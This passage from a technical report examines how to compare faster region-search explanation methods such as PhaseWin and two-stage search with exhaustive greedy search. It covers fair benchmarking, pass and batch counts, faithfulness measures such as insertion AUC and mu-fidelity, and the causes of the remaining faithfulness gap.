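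The 29-fold speedup also came with a large drop in insertion AUC, from 0.116 to 0.079. RISE, the random masking method, scored 0.070, so PhaseWin recovered only 19% of greedy search's lead over RISE. When both methods used 100 regions, PhaseWin recovered 53% of that lead, with a 6.7-fold speedup. All the 50-region speedups for detector failures have the same mismatch in region counts, because greedy search ran only with 100 regions in those tests.

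### A procedure for a fair comparison

A comparison can avoid such problems with six rules:

1. Use the same network, inputs and target for every method.
2. Use the same regions, the same baseline value for hidden regions and the same score.
3. Count every pass that a method needs to produce its ranking, including set-up.
4. Time all methods on the same hardware, and report the batch size.
5. Subtract the results input by input, and give an interval for the average difference.
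6. Repeat the comparison at several budgets.

PhaseWin's results depend on which label it explains, even when the images are the same. On 2,000 images that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified, PhaseWin recovered 85% of greedy search's lead over RISE in insertion AUC when it explained the wrong label, and 81% when it explained the correct one. For CLIP RN101, the shares were 75% and 69%.

Scores from different papers are rarely comparable. Gu and colleagues report an insertion AUC of 0.793 for greedy search on images that ResNet-101 classified correctly. In their later work on starting sets, the same search on the same network scored 0.841. The later work divided images into 64 SLICO superpixels instead of 50 SLIC superpixels, and may also have used a different sample of images. The 0.048 difference is larger than the gap between greedy search and PhaseWin in either paper (0.025 and 0.036). A reader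 who compared PhaseWin's score from the later paper with greedy search's from the earlier one would wrongly conclude that PhaseWin was better.

Leaving out set-up can make a search appear to need fewer passes when it actually needs more. When TRACE supplied the starting set for PhaseWin on images that ResNet-101 misclassified, with the correct label as the target, the total rose from about 1,800 passes to 1,860. Gu and colleagues include TRACE's own passes, up to 160, in that total. Without them, the combination would have appeared to need about 100 fewer passes than PhaseWin alone. A complete count would also include the passes used to compute any gradient map that the search starts from, with backward passes in a separate column.

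Rankings of 50 and 100 regions produce insertion curves with 50 and 100 steps, so their AUCs average the response at different points. To make the AUCs comparable, an evaluator can convert both rankings into an order of pixels and measure the response at the same percentages of visible area.

### What an average gap hides

Insertion AUC varies much more between images than between two good searches on the same image. If s is the standard deviation of the AUC across images, and r is the correlation between the two methods' scores, the standard deviation of their difference is

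s · √(2(1 − r))

Suppose s is 0.25 and r is 0.95. With 100 images, the 95% interval for each method's average is about ±0.049, so two methods that differ by 0.025 have widely overlapping intervals. The interval for the average difference is only ±0.015, so it excludes zero.

Gu and colleagues calculated such differences for 27,000 pairs of rankings from three classifiers. On average, greedy search led PhaseWin by 4.1 points of insertion AUC (one point is 0.01). It led by more than 10 points in 13.1% of the pairs. These pairs contributed 53.7% of its total advantage, summed over all the pairs where it led, so their average gap was at least 17 points. A user who needs one reliable explanation therefore risks a much larger gap than the average of 4.1 points suggests.

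Gu and colleagues also state that the gap stays within 2 points once they exclude these pairs. But they exclude only pairs where greedy search did much better, and keep any where PhaseWin did. Trimming only one side would shrink the gap between almost any two methods. A median, or an equal trim on both sides, would be fairer.

The 27,000 pairs are also not independent. Each classifier contributes 5,000 correctly classified images and 2,000 misclassified ones that each appear twice, with different targets. A bootstrap interval should therefore come from resampling whole images, as Yang and colleagues do with whole driving scenes.

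### Curves instead of single points

Most of these methods have a setting that controls the tradeoff between passes and faithfulness, such as the number of random masks in RISE or the window size in PhaseWin, and a single result covers only one value of it. If an evaluator runs each method at several settings and plots insertion AUC against passes, readers can compare the methods at the same number of passes or at the same faithfulness. They can also see where two curves cross, since the best method at 200 passes may not be the best at 2,000.

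Gu and colleagues plot such a curve for PhaseWin, but their tables give only one budget for each random method, so the tables don't show how much worse RISE would do with 1,000 masks instead of 5,000. The evaluator should also choose settings on separate images, because the best of ten settings on the test images will look better than it is.

Some researchers combine faithfulness and cost in one number instead. The accuracy–cost ratio in the PhaseWin experiments is

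10,000 · insertion AUC / forward passes

This ratio can favour poor explanations that need few passes. On images that CLIP RN101 misclassified, with the wrong label as the target, the gradient-based method IGOS++ had the lowest insertion AUC, 0.153, but its ratio was 31.2 because the table counts only 49 passes for it. PhaseWin had an insertion AUC of 0.426 and a ratio of 4.2. A random ranking needs no passes, so its ratio is infinite. For the dog photograph, random rankings have an average insertion AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.80 for greedy search.

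The ratio also favors coarse regions. On COCO, greedy search had a ratio of 2.04 with 50 regions and 0.54 with 100, although its insertion AUC was better with 100. Gu and colleagues warn that the ratio is meaningful only when faithfulness is high enough. Some of the published ratios are also wrong. In the CLIP RN101 test, the table gives 1.27 for RISE and 4.73 for HSIC, but the ratios calculated from their scores and passes are 0.51 and 1.54. A more useful single number would be the fewest passes a method needs to recover, say, 90% of greedy search's lead over RISE.

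### When passes and seconds disagree

A graphics processor can process many masked pictures at once, as a batch. If it has spare capacity, a batch of 32 may take little longer than a single picture. The running time then depends on how many batches must run one after another, so a search that makes fewer passes can take longer if it needs more batches in sequence.

Greedy search can score all the candidates in a round in one batch, whereas the simplest version of PhaseWin rescores one region at a time within a phase. An invented but plausible PhaseWin run on 50 regions has five global scans, of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 regions, and 115 single rescorings. With a two-sided score, this takes 530 passes, close to the 537 that Gu and colleagues report for Grounding DINO. The table shows how many successive batches each search needs.

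| Pictures per batch | Greedy search | PhaseWin | Greedy search divided by PhaseWin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,550 | 530 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 338 | 154 | 2.2 |
| 32 | 104 | 127 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 120 | 0.4 |

If every batch took the same time, PhaseWin would be almost five times as fast without batching, but less than half as fast with batches of 100. A large model may fill the processor with only a few pictures, in which case the upper rows are more realistic. The versions of PhaseWin that rescore several regions together would also need fewer batches. Gu and colleagues report only the number of passes, so their speedups in seconds are unknown.

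TRACE needs five successive batches for its 160 sets because the 32 sets in each round are independent. A count of passes does not reflect this parallelism or the parallel refinement in the two-stage search.

If a program caches the responses to sets it has already scored, the count of passes should include only those that ran. The kind of caching that AttriBoT uses makes a pass faster without removing it, so it reduces the time in seconds but not the number of passes.

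Measuring running time in seconds also allows a comparison with gradient methods. On questions that Qwen2.5-VL-3B got wrong, TRACE took 16 seconds per case, compared with 11 for LLaVA-CAM and 22 for IGOS++. Memory use differed more. Gu and colleagues measured 7.2 gigabytes for TRACE, 27.1 for LLaVA-CAM and 35.2 for IGOS++, although a memory-saving version lowered the last two to 16.0 and 18.4. Memory use also affects speed, because it limits the batch size.

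A useful report of computing resources would therefore give the number of passes, the number of successive batches, the running time in seconds on a named processor, and the peak memory.

### A measure that the search doesn't optimize

Insertion and deletion AUC measure nearly the same quantity that the search optimizes. The region that scores highest in a greedy search may matter to the network, or its masked picture may just happen to produce a high response. The insertion test can't distinguish between the two because it runs the network on the same masked pictures. An evaluator could use grey as the baseline for the search and a blurred picture as the baseline for the test, or use a different measure.

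One such measure is μ-fidelity, which Umang Bhatt and colleagues proposed in 2020. The evaluator draws many random sets S of the same size and calculates the correlation between two quantities:

- the sum of the map's values over S
- f(U) − f(U∖S), the fall in the response when S is hidden

The dog photograph has six pairs of regions. Hiding a pair lowers the response by 0.80 for the head and body, 0.55 for the head and lawn, 0.50 for the head and sky, 0.30 for the body and lawn, 0.25 for the body and sky, and 0.10 for the lawn and sky. If the map uses the marginal gains from greedy search (0.525, 0.25, 0.075 and 0), the correlation is 0.99. If it uses the values 4, 3, 2 and 1, the correlation is 0.96. Both maps rank the regions in the same order, so insertion and deletion AUC would be the same for both, but μ-fidelity differs because it also depends on the sizes of the values.

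The table shows Gu and colleagues' results for correctly classified images.

| Method | Insertion AUC, CLIP ViT-L/14 | μ-fidelity, CLIP ViT-L/14 | Insertion AUC, CLIP RN101 | μ-fidelity, CLIP RN101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.440 | 0.188 | 0.350 | 0.208 |
| IGOS++ | 0.522 | 0.179 | 0.287 | 0.222 |
| RISE | 0.636 | 0.151 | 0.463 | 0.173 |
| HSIC | 0.676 | 0.160 | 0.441 | 0.184 |
| Greedy search | 0.824 | 0.174 | 0.653 | 0.210 |
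| PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.172 | 0.598 | 0.205 |

Greedy search's large lead disappears. On CLIP ViT-L/14 it scores below plain gradients, and on CLIP RN101 it scores slightly above them but below IGOS++, which has the worst insertion AUC on that network. Greedy search's advantage therefore depends heavily on the measure. These results don't show that gradients are more faithful, because all the correlations are low (a correlation of 0.174 explains about 3% of the variance), the table has no intervals, and Gu and colleagues don't specify which values they gave to the ranked regions.

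The loss from using PhaseWin remains small on μ-fidelity, where PhaseWin recovers 89% of greedy search's lead over RISE on CLIP ViT-L/14 and 85% on CLIP RN101. The corresponding figures for insertion AUC are 87% and 71%.

The gap between PhaseWin and greedy search is larger on the energy pointing game, which measures the share of a map's total value that falls on the labelled object, than on insertion AUC. With Grounding DINO and 100 regions, PhaseWin's share was lower than greedy search's by 20% on COCO, 14% on RefCOCO and 34% on LVIS, while its insertion AUC was lower by 6%, 1% and 9%. However, maps score higher on the energy pointing game when they match human labels, even though a network may rely on things outside the object.

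### Masked pictures that the network never saw in training

A photograph with half its regions painted grey is unlike the pictures in most training sets. If the network's response falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar input.

Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to separate these effects in 2019. Their test, called ROAR, removes the pixels that a method rates most important from every picture in the training and test sets, then trains a new network on the altered pictures, so a fall in accuracy should reflect missing information rather than unfamiliar input. Many common gradient-based maps were no better than random selection at identifying important pixels. Even with 90% of the pixels removed at random, a retrained network classified more than 60% of ImageNet pictures correctly, which suggests that much of the collapse in an ordinary deletion test comes from unfamiliar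 input.

One objection to ROAR is that the retrained network can learn to use evidence the original ignored, so the test measures what information the pictures contain rather than what the original network relied on. The outline of the removed pixels can also reveal the class. Yao Rong and colleagues pointed out this second problem in 2022 and proposed filling removed pixels with noisy averages of their neighbours, which hides the outline and makes retraining unnecessary.

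ROAR is also impractical for greedy search. Explaining ImageNet's 1.28 million training images at 1,736 passes each would take about 2.2 billion passes before any retraining.

Hase and colleagues, whose local search was described earlier, studied the problem in text classifiers in 2021. They argued that responses to unfamiliar inputs partly reflect chance factors in training, such as the network's random starting weights, which an explanation shouldn't depend on. They proposed including randomly masked texts in the original training, so that masked inputs are familiar when the search begins. This made the networks less sensitive to how words were hidden. The method can help developers who train their own networks, but not someone explaining an existing one.

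How the input is masked also matters. Saachi Jain and colleagues found in 2022 that blacking out parts of a picture pushed a convolutional network towards unrelated classes. Vision transformers divide a picture into patches, and leaving some patches out entirely greatly reduced the effect. Deleting sentences from a long context is similar to leaving out patches, since the remaining text often still looks ordinary.

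A network's responses to masked pictures are worth measuring as a test of robustness. If a driving planner fails when part of one camera image turns grey, its operators will want to know, because dirt on the lens could have a similar effect. But the failure doesn't show which evidence the planner used on the clean picture.

The problem may not cancel out even when two searches use the same masks, because greedy search tries more masked pictures than a faster search and so has more chances to find one with an accidentally high response. Part of its advantage could then be an artefact, and the faithfulness gap would overstate the real loss. One way to test this would be to explain a randomly chosen class unrelated to the picture. If greedy search still produced a high insertion AUC, it would be exploiting accidental responses to the masks. The PhaseWin experiments don't include this test.

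### Whether the gap matters in use

Developers often use explanations to investigate errors. Gu and colleagues report how often each method succeeded in explaining failures on COCO objects that Grounding DINO found but misclassified, using a measure from Visual Precision Search. The success rate was 69.7% for greedy search with 100 regions, 63.8% for PhaseWin with 100 regions, 51.4% for PhaseWin with 50 regions, and 50.3% for RISE. PhaseWin with 50 regions recovered 37% of greedy search's lead over RISE in insertion AUC, the usual measure, but only 6% of its lead in success rate.

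Yang and colleagues tested a different use. They asked whether maps from their two-stage search can predict when a planned path will collide with another object. They treated each map as a distribution p over all the pixels of the six camera images and calculated three statistics:

- Entropy, −Σ p · log p, is low when a few pixels hold most of the importance.
- Spatial variance is the average squared distance of the importance from its centre within each camera image, weighted by the importance of each camera.
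- The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the importance is divided among the six cameras. It is 0 when all have equal shares.

A logistic regression combined the three into one risk score. The evaluation metric was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collision case has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without a collision, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Planner | Two-stage maps | RISE maps | Ten facts about the scene, no maps |
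|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.768 ± 0.036 | 0.642 ± 0.067 | 0.702 |
| UniAD | 0.770 ± 0.040 | 0.651 ± 0.063 | 0.689 |
| GenAD | 0.765 ± 0.033 | 0.728 ± 0.109 | 0.477 |

The facts in the last column include the car's speed and the number of objects within five metres. On BridgeAD and UniAD, these facts predicted collisions better than the RISE maps but worse than the two-stage maps. When Yang and colleagues fitted the regression on 80% of the scenes and tested it on the rest, the two-stage maps still reached 0.763, 0.782 and 0.779. The intervals for the RISE and two-stage maps overlap only on GenAD.

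So the choice of explanation method can matter in practice, but faithfulness may not be the reason. RISE averages over many random masks, which tends to produce smoother maps, and the three statistics measure how concentrated a map is. The difference in usefulness could come from the maps' texture. The next table compares the two-stage search's advantage over RISE on each measure.

| Planner | Insertion AUC, increase | Deletion AUC, decrease | Collision AUROC, increase |
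|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.117 | 0.214 | 0.126 |
| UniAD | 0.041 | 0.186 | 0.119 |
| GenAD | 0.184 | 0.143 | 0.037 |

The planner with the largest improvement in insertion AUC had the smallest improvement in collision prediction. The improvements in deletion AUC followed the same order as those in collision prediction, but three planners are too few to establish a relationship.

Yang and colleagues didn't test greedy maps for collision prediction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the remaining gap to greedy search matters. Running greedy search on the whole validation set would take one machine more than a year for UniAD. However, they had already run it on 1,000 samples to measure faithfulness, and could calculate the three statistics from those maps without further search. The interval for each AUROC would be roughly ±0.09 with so few samples, but a paired comparison on the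 same samples could detect a smaller difference. UniAD would be the most informative case, because greedy search has a clear lead in insertion AUC but not in deletion AUC. If the greedy maps predicted collisions no better than the two-stage maps, the loss in insertion AUC wouldn't matter for predicting collisions.

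## What determines the remaining gap

The gap to exhaustive greedy search has several causes. Grouping regions restricts which rankings a search can produce, some regions matter only in combination, old gains can predict new ones poorly, and some outputs are harder to explain than others. Where the gap matters, the remedy depends on the cause. For example, smaller groups can help the two-stage search, but PhaseWin has no groups and loses faithfulness for other reasons.

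### Groups restrict the ranking

The two-stage search ranks every region of one group before starting the next. With four regions in two groups of two, it can produce only 8 of the 24 possible rankings. The best ranking may be one of the other 16, even if no region affects the value of another.

The following example is invented for this report. Region a₁ adds 0.50 to the score, a₂ adds 0.02, b₁ adds 0.28 and b₂ adds 0.20, regardless of which other regions are visible. The groups are {a₁, a₂}, which adds 0.52, and {b₁, b₂}, which adds 0.48.

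| Step | Greedy search adds | Score | Two-stage search adds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ | 0.50 | a₁ | 0.50 |
| 2 | b₁ | 0.78 | a₂ | 0.52 |
| 3 | b₂ | 0.98 | b₁ | 0.80 |
| 4 | a₂ | 1.00 | b₂ | 1.00 |
| Average | | 0.815 | | 0.705 |

The nearly worthless a₂ comes second only because it shares a group with a₁. For any additive score, the loss is

(1/n) · sum of (higher value − lower value) over all pairs of regions in the wrong order

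Swapping two adjacent items that are in the wrong order raises the sum of exactly one prefix of the ranking, by the difference between the two items' values. Sorting the whole ranking this way swaps each misplaced pair once. Here a₂ is wrongly ranked ahead of b₁ and b₂, whose values differ from its own by 0.26 and 0.18, so the loss is (0.26 + 0.18)/4 = 0.11.

If a₁ shared a group with b₁ instead, the two-stage search would find the greedy ranking and lose nothing. Avoiding this loss requires grouping regions of similar value, and these aren't always parts of the same object. A dog's head and back, for example, may differ greatly in value.

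If the score is additive, each region's marginal gain equals its value, so sorting the regions by gain removes the whole loss. Yang and colleagues already compute these gains for their maps, so one can test for this cause by sorting the regions, recomputing the insertion and deletion curves, and measuring how much of the gap closes. If some of it remains, the score isn't additive, and interactions between regions must contribute to the gap.

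Another test compares the losses in the two AUCs. If the network's response is additive, a worse order lowers insertion AUC and raises deletion AUC by the same amount, 0.11 in the example. On the driving planners, the two-stage search lost the following amounts relative to greedy search:

| Planner | Loss in insertion AUC | Loss in deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.044 | 0.059 |
| UniAD | 0.100 | 0.001 |
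| GenAD | 0.058 | 0.027 |

Restricted rankings of an additive response therefore can't explain UniAD's low recovered share in insertion. Either UniAD's regions interact, or the unexplained conversion of distances into AUCs distorts the comparison.

### Group size and scattered evidence

In an earlier example, 120 regions formed 20 groups of six, and only six regions mattered, each in a different group. Greedy search ranks these regions 1st to 6th. The two-stage search ranks them 1st, 7th, 13th, 19th, 25th and 31st, because it fills the places in between with useless regions. In general, if k regions of equal value lie in k different groups of g regions and together account for a score of 1, the average score over all prefixes falls by

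(k − 1)(g − 1) / 2n

The loss grows with group size and the number of separate pieces of evidence. It disappears when all the important regions share a group. The table combines this formula with the earlier count of forward passes, again for 120 regions, six of which matter.

| Regions per group | Forward passes | Loss in average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,020 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 2,120 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 1,530 | 0.063 |
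| 6 | 1,260 | 0.104 |
| 10 | 1,476 | 0.188 |

Groups of six need the fewest passes, but groups of four cut the loss by 40% with 21% more passes. Groups of ten are worse on both counts. A user who cares about faithfulness should therefore start with groups somewhat smaller than the size that needs the fewest passes.

These calculations assume an additive score, and their relevance to real networks is a conjecture. Yang and colleagues report results for only one way of forming groups and don't give the group size. One could test the prediction by counting how many different groups the first ten regions of each greedy ranking fall into. If scattered evidence causes the loss, the gap should be larger on inputs where those regions fall into more groups.

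### Combinations can favour groups

Interactions between regions can make the faster, two-stage search better than greedy search. In another invented example, scored by sufficiency alone, regions u and v add 0.8 when both are visible and nothing otherwise, while w and x add 0.1 each. Neither u nor v raises the score alone, so greedy search picks w and x first. Its prefixes score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0, an average of 0.375. With the groups {u, v} and {w, x}, the two-stage search starts with u and v. Its prefixes score 0, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.675.

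This advantage depends on the score. With equal weights on sufficiency and necessity, greedy search also picks u and v first, because hiding either one lowers the response by 0.8. Gu and colleagues derive how the two-sided score changes an interaction. In the notation used earlier, with S′ for all the regions other than i, j and those in S, their result is

interaction in F, given S = ½ · (interaction in f, given S) − ½ · (interaction in f, given S′)

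In the example, u and v interact equally strongly whether w and x are visible or hidden, so the two terms cancel. The two-sided score is then additive, so greedy search can easily optimize it.

The terms don't cancel when the picture contains the same combination twice. Suppose a photograph shows two bicycles, and the classifier needs both wheels of at least one. The first complete pair of wheels adds 0.8, the second adds nothing, and two other regions add 0.1 each. A single wheel isn't sufficient, and it isn't necessary either, because the other bicycle remains when that wheel is removed. Greedy search therefore begins with the two weak regions, even with the two-sided score. Its insertion AUC is 0.58 or 0.45, depending on how it breaks ties. If each pair of wheels forms a group, the two-stage search reaches 0.72.

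Evidence from real networks comes from CoPAIR, which tests groups and pairs of groups to find a starting set for greedy search. The table shows how much CoPAIR changed the average two-sided score compared with greedy search alone, calculated from the AUCs that Gu and colleagues report.

| Label to explain | CLIP RN101 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | +0.004 | −0.008 |
| Wrong prediction | +0.008 | −0.009 |
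| True class that the network missed | +0.006 | −0.007 |

Groups helped on one network and hurt on the other for all three kinds of label. Gu and colleagues suggest that CLIP RN101 responds better to coarser units of evidence. The changes are all smaller than 0.01 and are reported without intervals, so the pattern is suggestive at best. CoPAIR also chooses its groups by sufficiency alone, which could itself change the result.

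CoPAIR's design assumes that, for the first few groups, single groups and pairs account for nearly all of the score. For three groups A, B and C, the part that this leaves out is

F(ABC) − F(AB) − F(AC) − F(BC) + F(A) + F(B) + F(C) − F(∅)

where AB stands for the regions of both A and B. Checking one such triple takes only eight sets, but Gu and colleagues don't report this check.

Interactions between single regions are even easier to measure, because greedy search already computes the gains needed. The change in a region's gain between the first and second rounds is its interaction with the region chosen first.

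### Old gains that mislead

PhaseWin's remaining gap must come mostly from gains that change while it isn't rescoring them. If gains never changed, its old gains would still be correct, and its ranking would nearly match greedy search's.

Gu and colleagues attribute much of the gap to images on which early gains are unreliable, and they found no such images in captioning. In classification, they put 13.1% of results in this group because greedy search led by more than 10 points of insertion AUC, and they report that the gap is within 2% when these results are excluded. But this criterion selects images by the size of the gap, regardless of how their gains behaved during the search.

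This one-sided selection favours PhaseWin. For a rough sense of how much, suppose the gaps were normally distributed, with the reported average of 4.1 points and the reported 13.1% of results above 10 points. Removing those results would lower the average to 2.8 points, even though this distribution includes no separate class of unstable images.

The real gaps have a heavier tail than the bell curve. Gaps above 10 points contribute 53.7% of greedy search's total advantage, compared with about 35% under the bell curve. So some images are probably special, but the 2% figure exaggerates how close the two searches are on the others.

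The share of gaps larger than 10 points also depends on the network. It is 20.1% for CLIP RN101, 11.4% for CLIP ViT-L/14 and 7.7% for ResNet-101.

A fairer test would measure instability without looking at PhaseWin's results. Greedy search records the gain of every remaining region in every round. An evaluator could calculate the rank correlation between the gains in one round and those five rounds later, then group the images by that correlation. If unstable gains cause the gap, it should be largest on the images with low correlations. Gu and colleagues don't report such a test.

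Changing gains can lead to extra passes instead of a larger faithfulness gap, because PhaseWin can start new scans when gains are unreliable. On Florence-2, where gains often grew during the search, PhaseWin saved few passes but stayed close to greedy search in faithfulness.

### Evidence split into fragments

CoPAIR (Gu et al.) attributes the unreliable gains to the segmentation. A fine partition can split one piece of evidence into several regions. If the borders cut a bicycle wheel into four pieces, for example, each piece may have almost no effect until the others are visible. Greedy search detects the increase because it rescores every piece after each addition, but PhaseWin may already have set the pieces aside. Larger regions would keep the wheel whole and make its first gain more reliable.

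The PhaseWin paper supports this explanation using the three results with the largest gaps. One comes from CLIP ViT-L/14, with the network's wrong prediction as the target, and two come from correctly classified images with CLIP RN101. When Gu and colleagues divided these images into fewer regions, PhaseWin came close to greedy search in both insertion and deletion and still used fewer passes. They conclude that the large gaps come from dividing the images into too many regions and don't show a general advantage of greedy search.

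Three cases chosen from the extreme end of 27,000 can't support such a broad conclusion. The worst results usually combine a real weakness with bad luck, so almost any change to the regions would probably have narrowed these gaps. Larger regions could also close a gap by making greedy search worse. If greedy search finds the fragments because it rescores everything, it has an advantage on those regions, even if the advantage would disappear with different ones.

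Comparing the two papers by Gu and colleagues gives better evidence. The classification images had about 41 regions in the PhaseWin experiments and about 63 in the CoPAIR experiments. Scores from the two papers aren't comparable, but each paper runs greedy search and PhaseWin on the same images, so the gap between the two methods is easier to compare. The last two columns of the table show how much of the gap at 63 regions closes when PhaseWin starts from a set found by CoPAIR or TRACE.

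| Network and prediction explained | Gap, about 41 regions | Gap, about 63 regions | Closed by CoPAIR | Closed by TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN101, correct | 0.054 | 0.099 | 101% | 69% |
| CLIP RN101, wrong | 0.057 | 0.108 | 87% | 62% |
| ResNet-101, correct | 0.025 | 0.036 | 28% | 47% |
| ResNet-101, wrong | 0.036 | 0.059 | 29% | 40% |

The gap was 43 to 90% larger with the finer regions, which is consistent with the fragmentation explanation. But the segmentation algorithm also changed, and the images and PhaseWin's settings may have differed too. In the caption test, the model with more regions had the smaller gap (0.005 compared with 0.013), but that test compared two different models.

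TRACE is a useful control because it searches only single regions, never groups. On ResNet-101, it closed more of the gap than CoPAIR, so a better starting set helped even without grouping regions. On CLIP RN101, CoPAIR closed 25 to 32 percentage points more than TRACE. Fragmentation may therefore explain much of the loss on CLIP RN101 but little of it on ResNet-101. A direct test would change only the number of regions and keep the images and settings fixed.

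### Which output the search explains

The same network can be easier or harder to explain depending on the label. The table averages the PhaseWin results over CLIP ViT-L/14, CLIP RN101 and ResNet-101. The recovered share uses RISE as its baseline.

| Label to explain | Greedy insertion AUC | Gap | Retained share | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction | 0.756 | 0.035 | 95.4% | 81% |
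| Wrong prediction | 0.611 | 0.045 | 92.7% | 83% |
| True class that the network missed | 0.398 | 0.053 | 86.8% | 79% |

Gu and colleagues expected a lower retained share for the missed true class because that class isn't the network's dominant output. But much of the decline comes from the denominator, greedy search's AUC, which falls by almost half from the first row to the last. Even if the gap had stayed at 0.035, the retained share would have fallen to 91%. The recovered share hardly changes.

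The first row also comes from different images than the other two, so the cleaner comparison is between the two labels for the misclassified images. On each of the three networks, PhaseWin's recovered share is 4 to 6 percentage points lower for the missed true class than for the wrong prediction. The label therefore seems to matter, but less than it appears from the retained shares.

One likely reason is that some regions of the picture count against the true class. On CLIP ViT-L/14, the probability of the true class averaged 0.74 at the highest point of the greedy insertion curve. With the whole picture visible, it must be below 0.5, because the network gives another class a higher probability. Adding the last regions in the ranking therefore lowers the true class's probability, and a good search has to leave those regions until the end. PhaseWin's scans look for regions with large positive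 gains, which may make it worse at ordering the harmful ones. The published averages can't confirm this conjecture.

The number of passes is another possible reason. On CLIP RN101, PhaseWin used 1,014 passes for the wrong prediction and 836 for the true class, so the shorter search may explain part of the larger loss for the true class. On CLIP ViT-L/14, however, it used slightly more passes for the true class and still recovered less.

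Object detection doesn't follow the same pattern. The next table gives PhaseWin's recovered share in insertion AUC for Grounding DINO, with both searches using 100 regions. The last column covers objects that the detector missed on COCO and LVIS, and cases where it located the wrong object on RefCOCO.

| Images | Correct result | Wrong category | Missed or wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 70% | 71% | 110% |
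| LVIS | 63% | 43% | 53% |
| RefCOCO | 97% | not tested | 104% |

PhaseWin slightly outperformed greedy search in two of the five tests on failures. The gap varies at least as much between collections as between correct and failed results, so a gap measured on correct predictions from one collection is a poor guide to the gap on failures in another.

### Object boundaries and thresholds

Groups that follow the outlines of objects may not always give a smaller gap. They are more likely to keep interacting regions together, such as the parts of a wheel, but they may also combine regions of very different value. Which effect matters more probably depends on the network. *ShapBPT* comes closest to testing this. It compared trees with grids and found that the advantage varied by network, but it didn't use greedy search, so the comparison doesn't show how boundaries affect the gap.

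Driving planners use pictures from several cameras, and a car at the edge of one picture can also appear in the next. If groups never cross from one picture to another, the two parts of that car always fall into different groups. Yang and colleagues merge neighbouring regions but don't specify how they treat the borders between cameras, so it is also only a conjecture that this contributes to the loss on UniAD.

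The test of PhaseWin's window size and exit rule showed that a larger budget brings it closer to greedy search. There is no separate published test of the thresholds that decide which regions become candidates, wait or drop out.

The guarantee that Gu and colleagues derive gives some idea of how these thresholds could matter. Apart from a small remainder, the first k regions reach at least this fraction of the best score for k regions:

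[1 − (1 − κ(1 + kρ)/k)ᵏ] / (1 + kρ)

κ is the smallest share of the best available gain that the search accepts. ρ is the threshold below which the search drops a region, expressed as a share of the gain from the region just added. For k = 50, accepting only the best region and dropping none (κ = 1, ρ = 0) guarantees 64%. Lowering κ to 0.4 reduces the guarantee to 33%, and raising ρ to 0.05 as well reduces it to 22%.

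These are worst-case figures, and their assumptions conflict with the equally weighted score that PhaseWin uses. They suggest that accepting weaker regions and dropping more of them are both risky, but they don't predict the size of the loss on real images.

### Finding the cause in practice

Someone who wants to use a faster search can look for the cause on a small sample before running it on everything.

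1. **Run both searches on about 100 random inputs.** Use the same regions, masks and score, and save every response. With 50 regions and a two-sided score, greedy search takes about 255,000 passes in total. If the gaps vary as much as in the bell curve above, the average will be accurate to about one point of insertion AUC. Include the kinds of output that the real application has to explain, such as errors.

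2. **Check the saved responses.** Calculate the losses in insertion and deletion separately, measure how gains change between greedy rounds, and count how many groups contain the top greedy regions. For a two-stage search, also sort the regions by their gains and recompute the curves. If the gap closes, the restricted ranking was the main problem and no further search is needed.

3. **Regroup the same regions.** Try groups of half the size, then random groups of the original size. If random groups do as well as neighbouring ones, the fit between groups and objects isn't helping. As a further check, cut each greedy ranking into consecutive blocks and use those as the groups. With an additive score, the two-stage search would then reproduce the greedy ranking, so any difference must come from interactions. These last groups only serve the diagnosis, because making them requires a full greedy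 search.

4. **Vary one setting at a time.** For PhaseWin, double the window but keep the exit rule, then restore the window and change the exit rule. Plot the gap against the number of passes each time. If more passes close the gap, the search was probably relying too long on old gains. If they don't, try fewer regions and rerun greedy search on those regions as well.

5. **Inspect the worst cases alongside ordinary ones.** Take the ten inputs with the largest gaps and ten at random. First repeat the fast search with a different random seed or, if it has no random steps, slightly shifted region borders, and rerun greedy search wherever the borders have moved. A gap that disappears may have been bad luck. For the gaps that remain, compare the two rankings and find the first region that greedy search placed much earlier. Its recorded gains will show whether it was valuable from the start or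 became valuable only after another region appeared.
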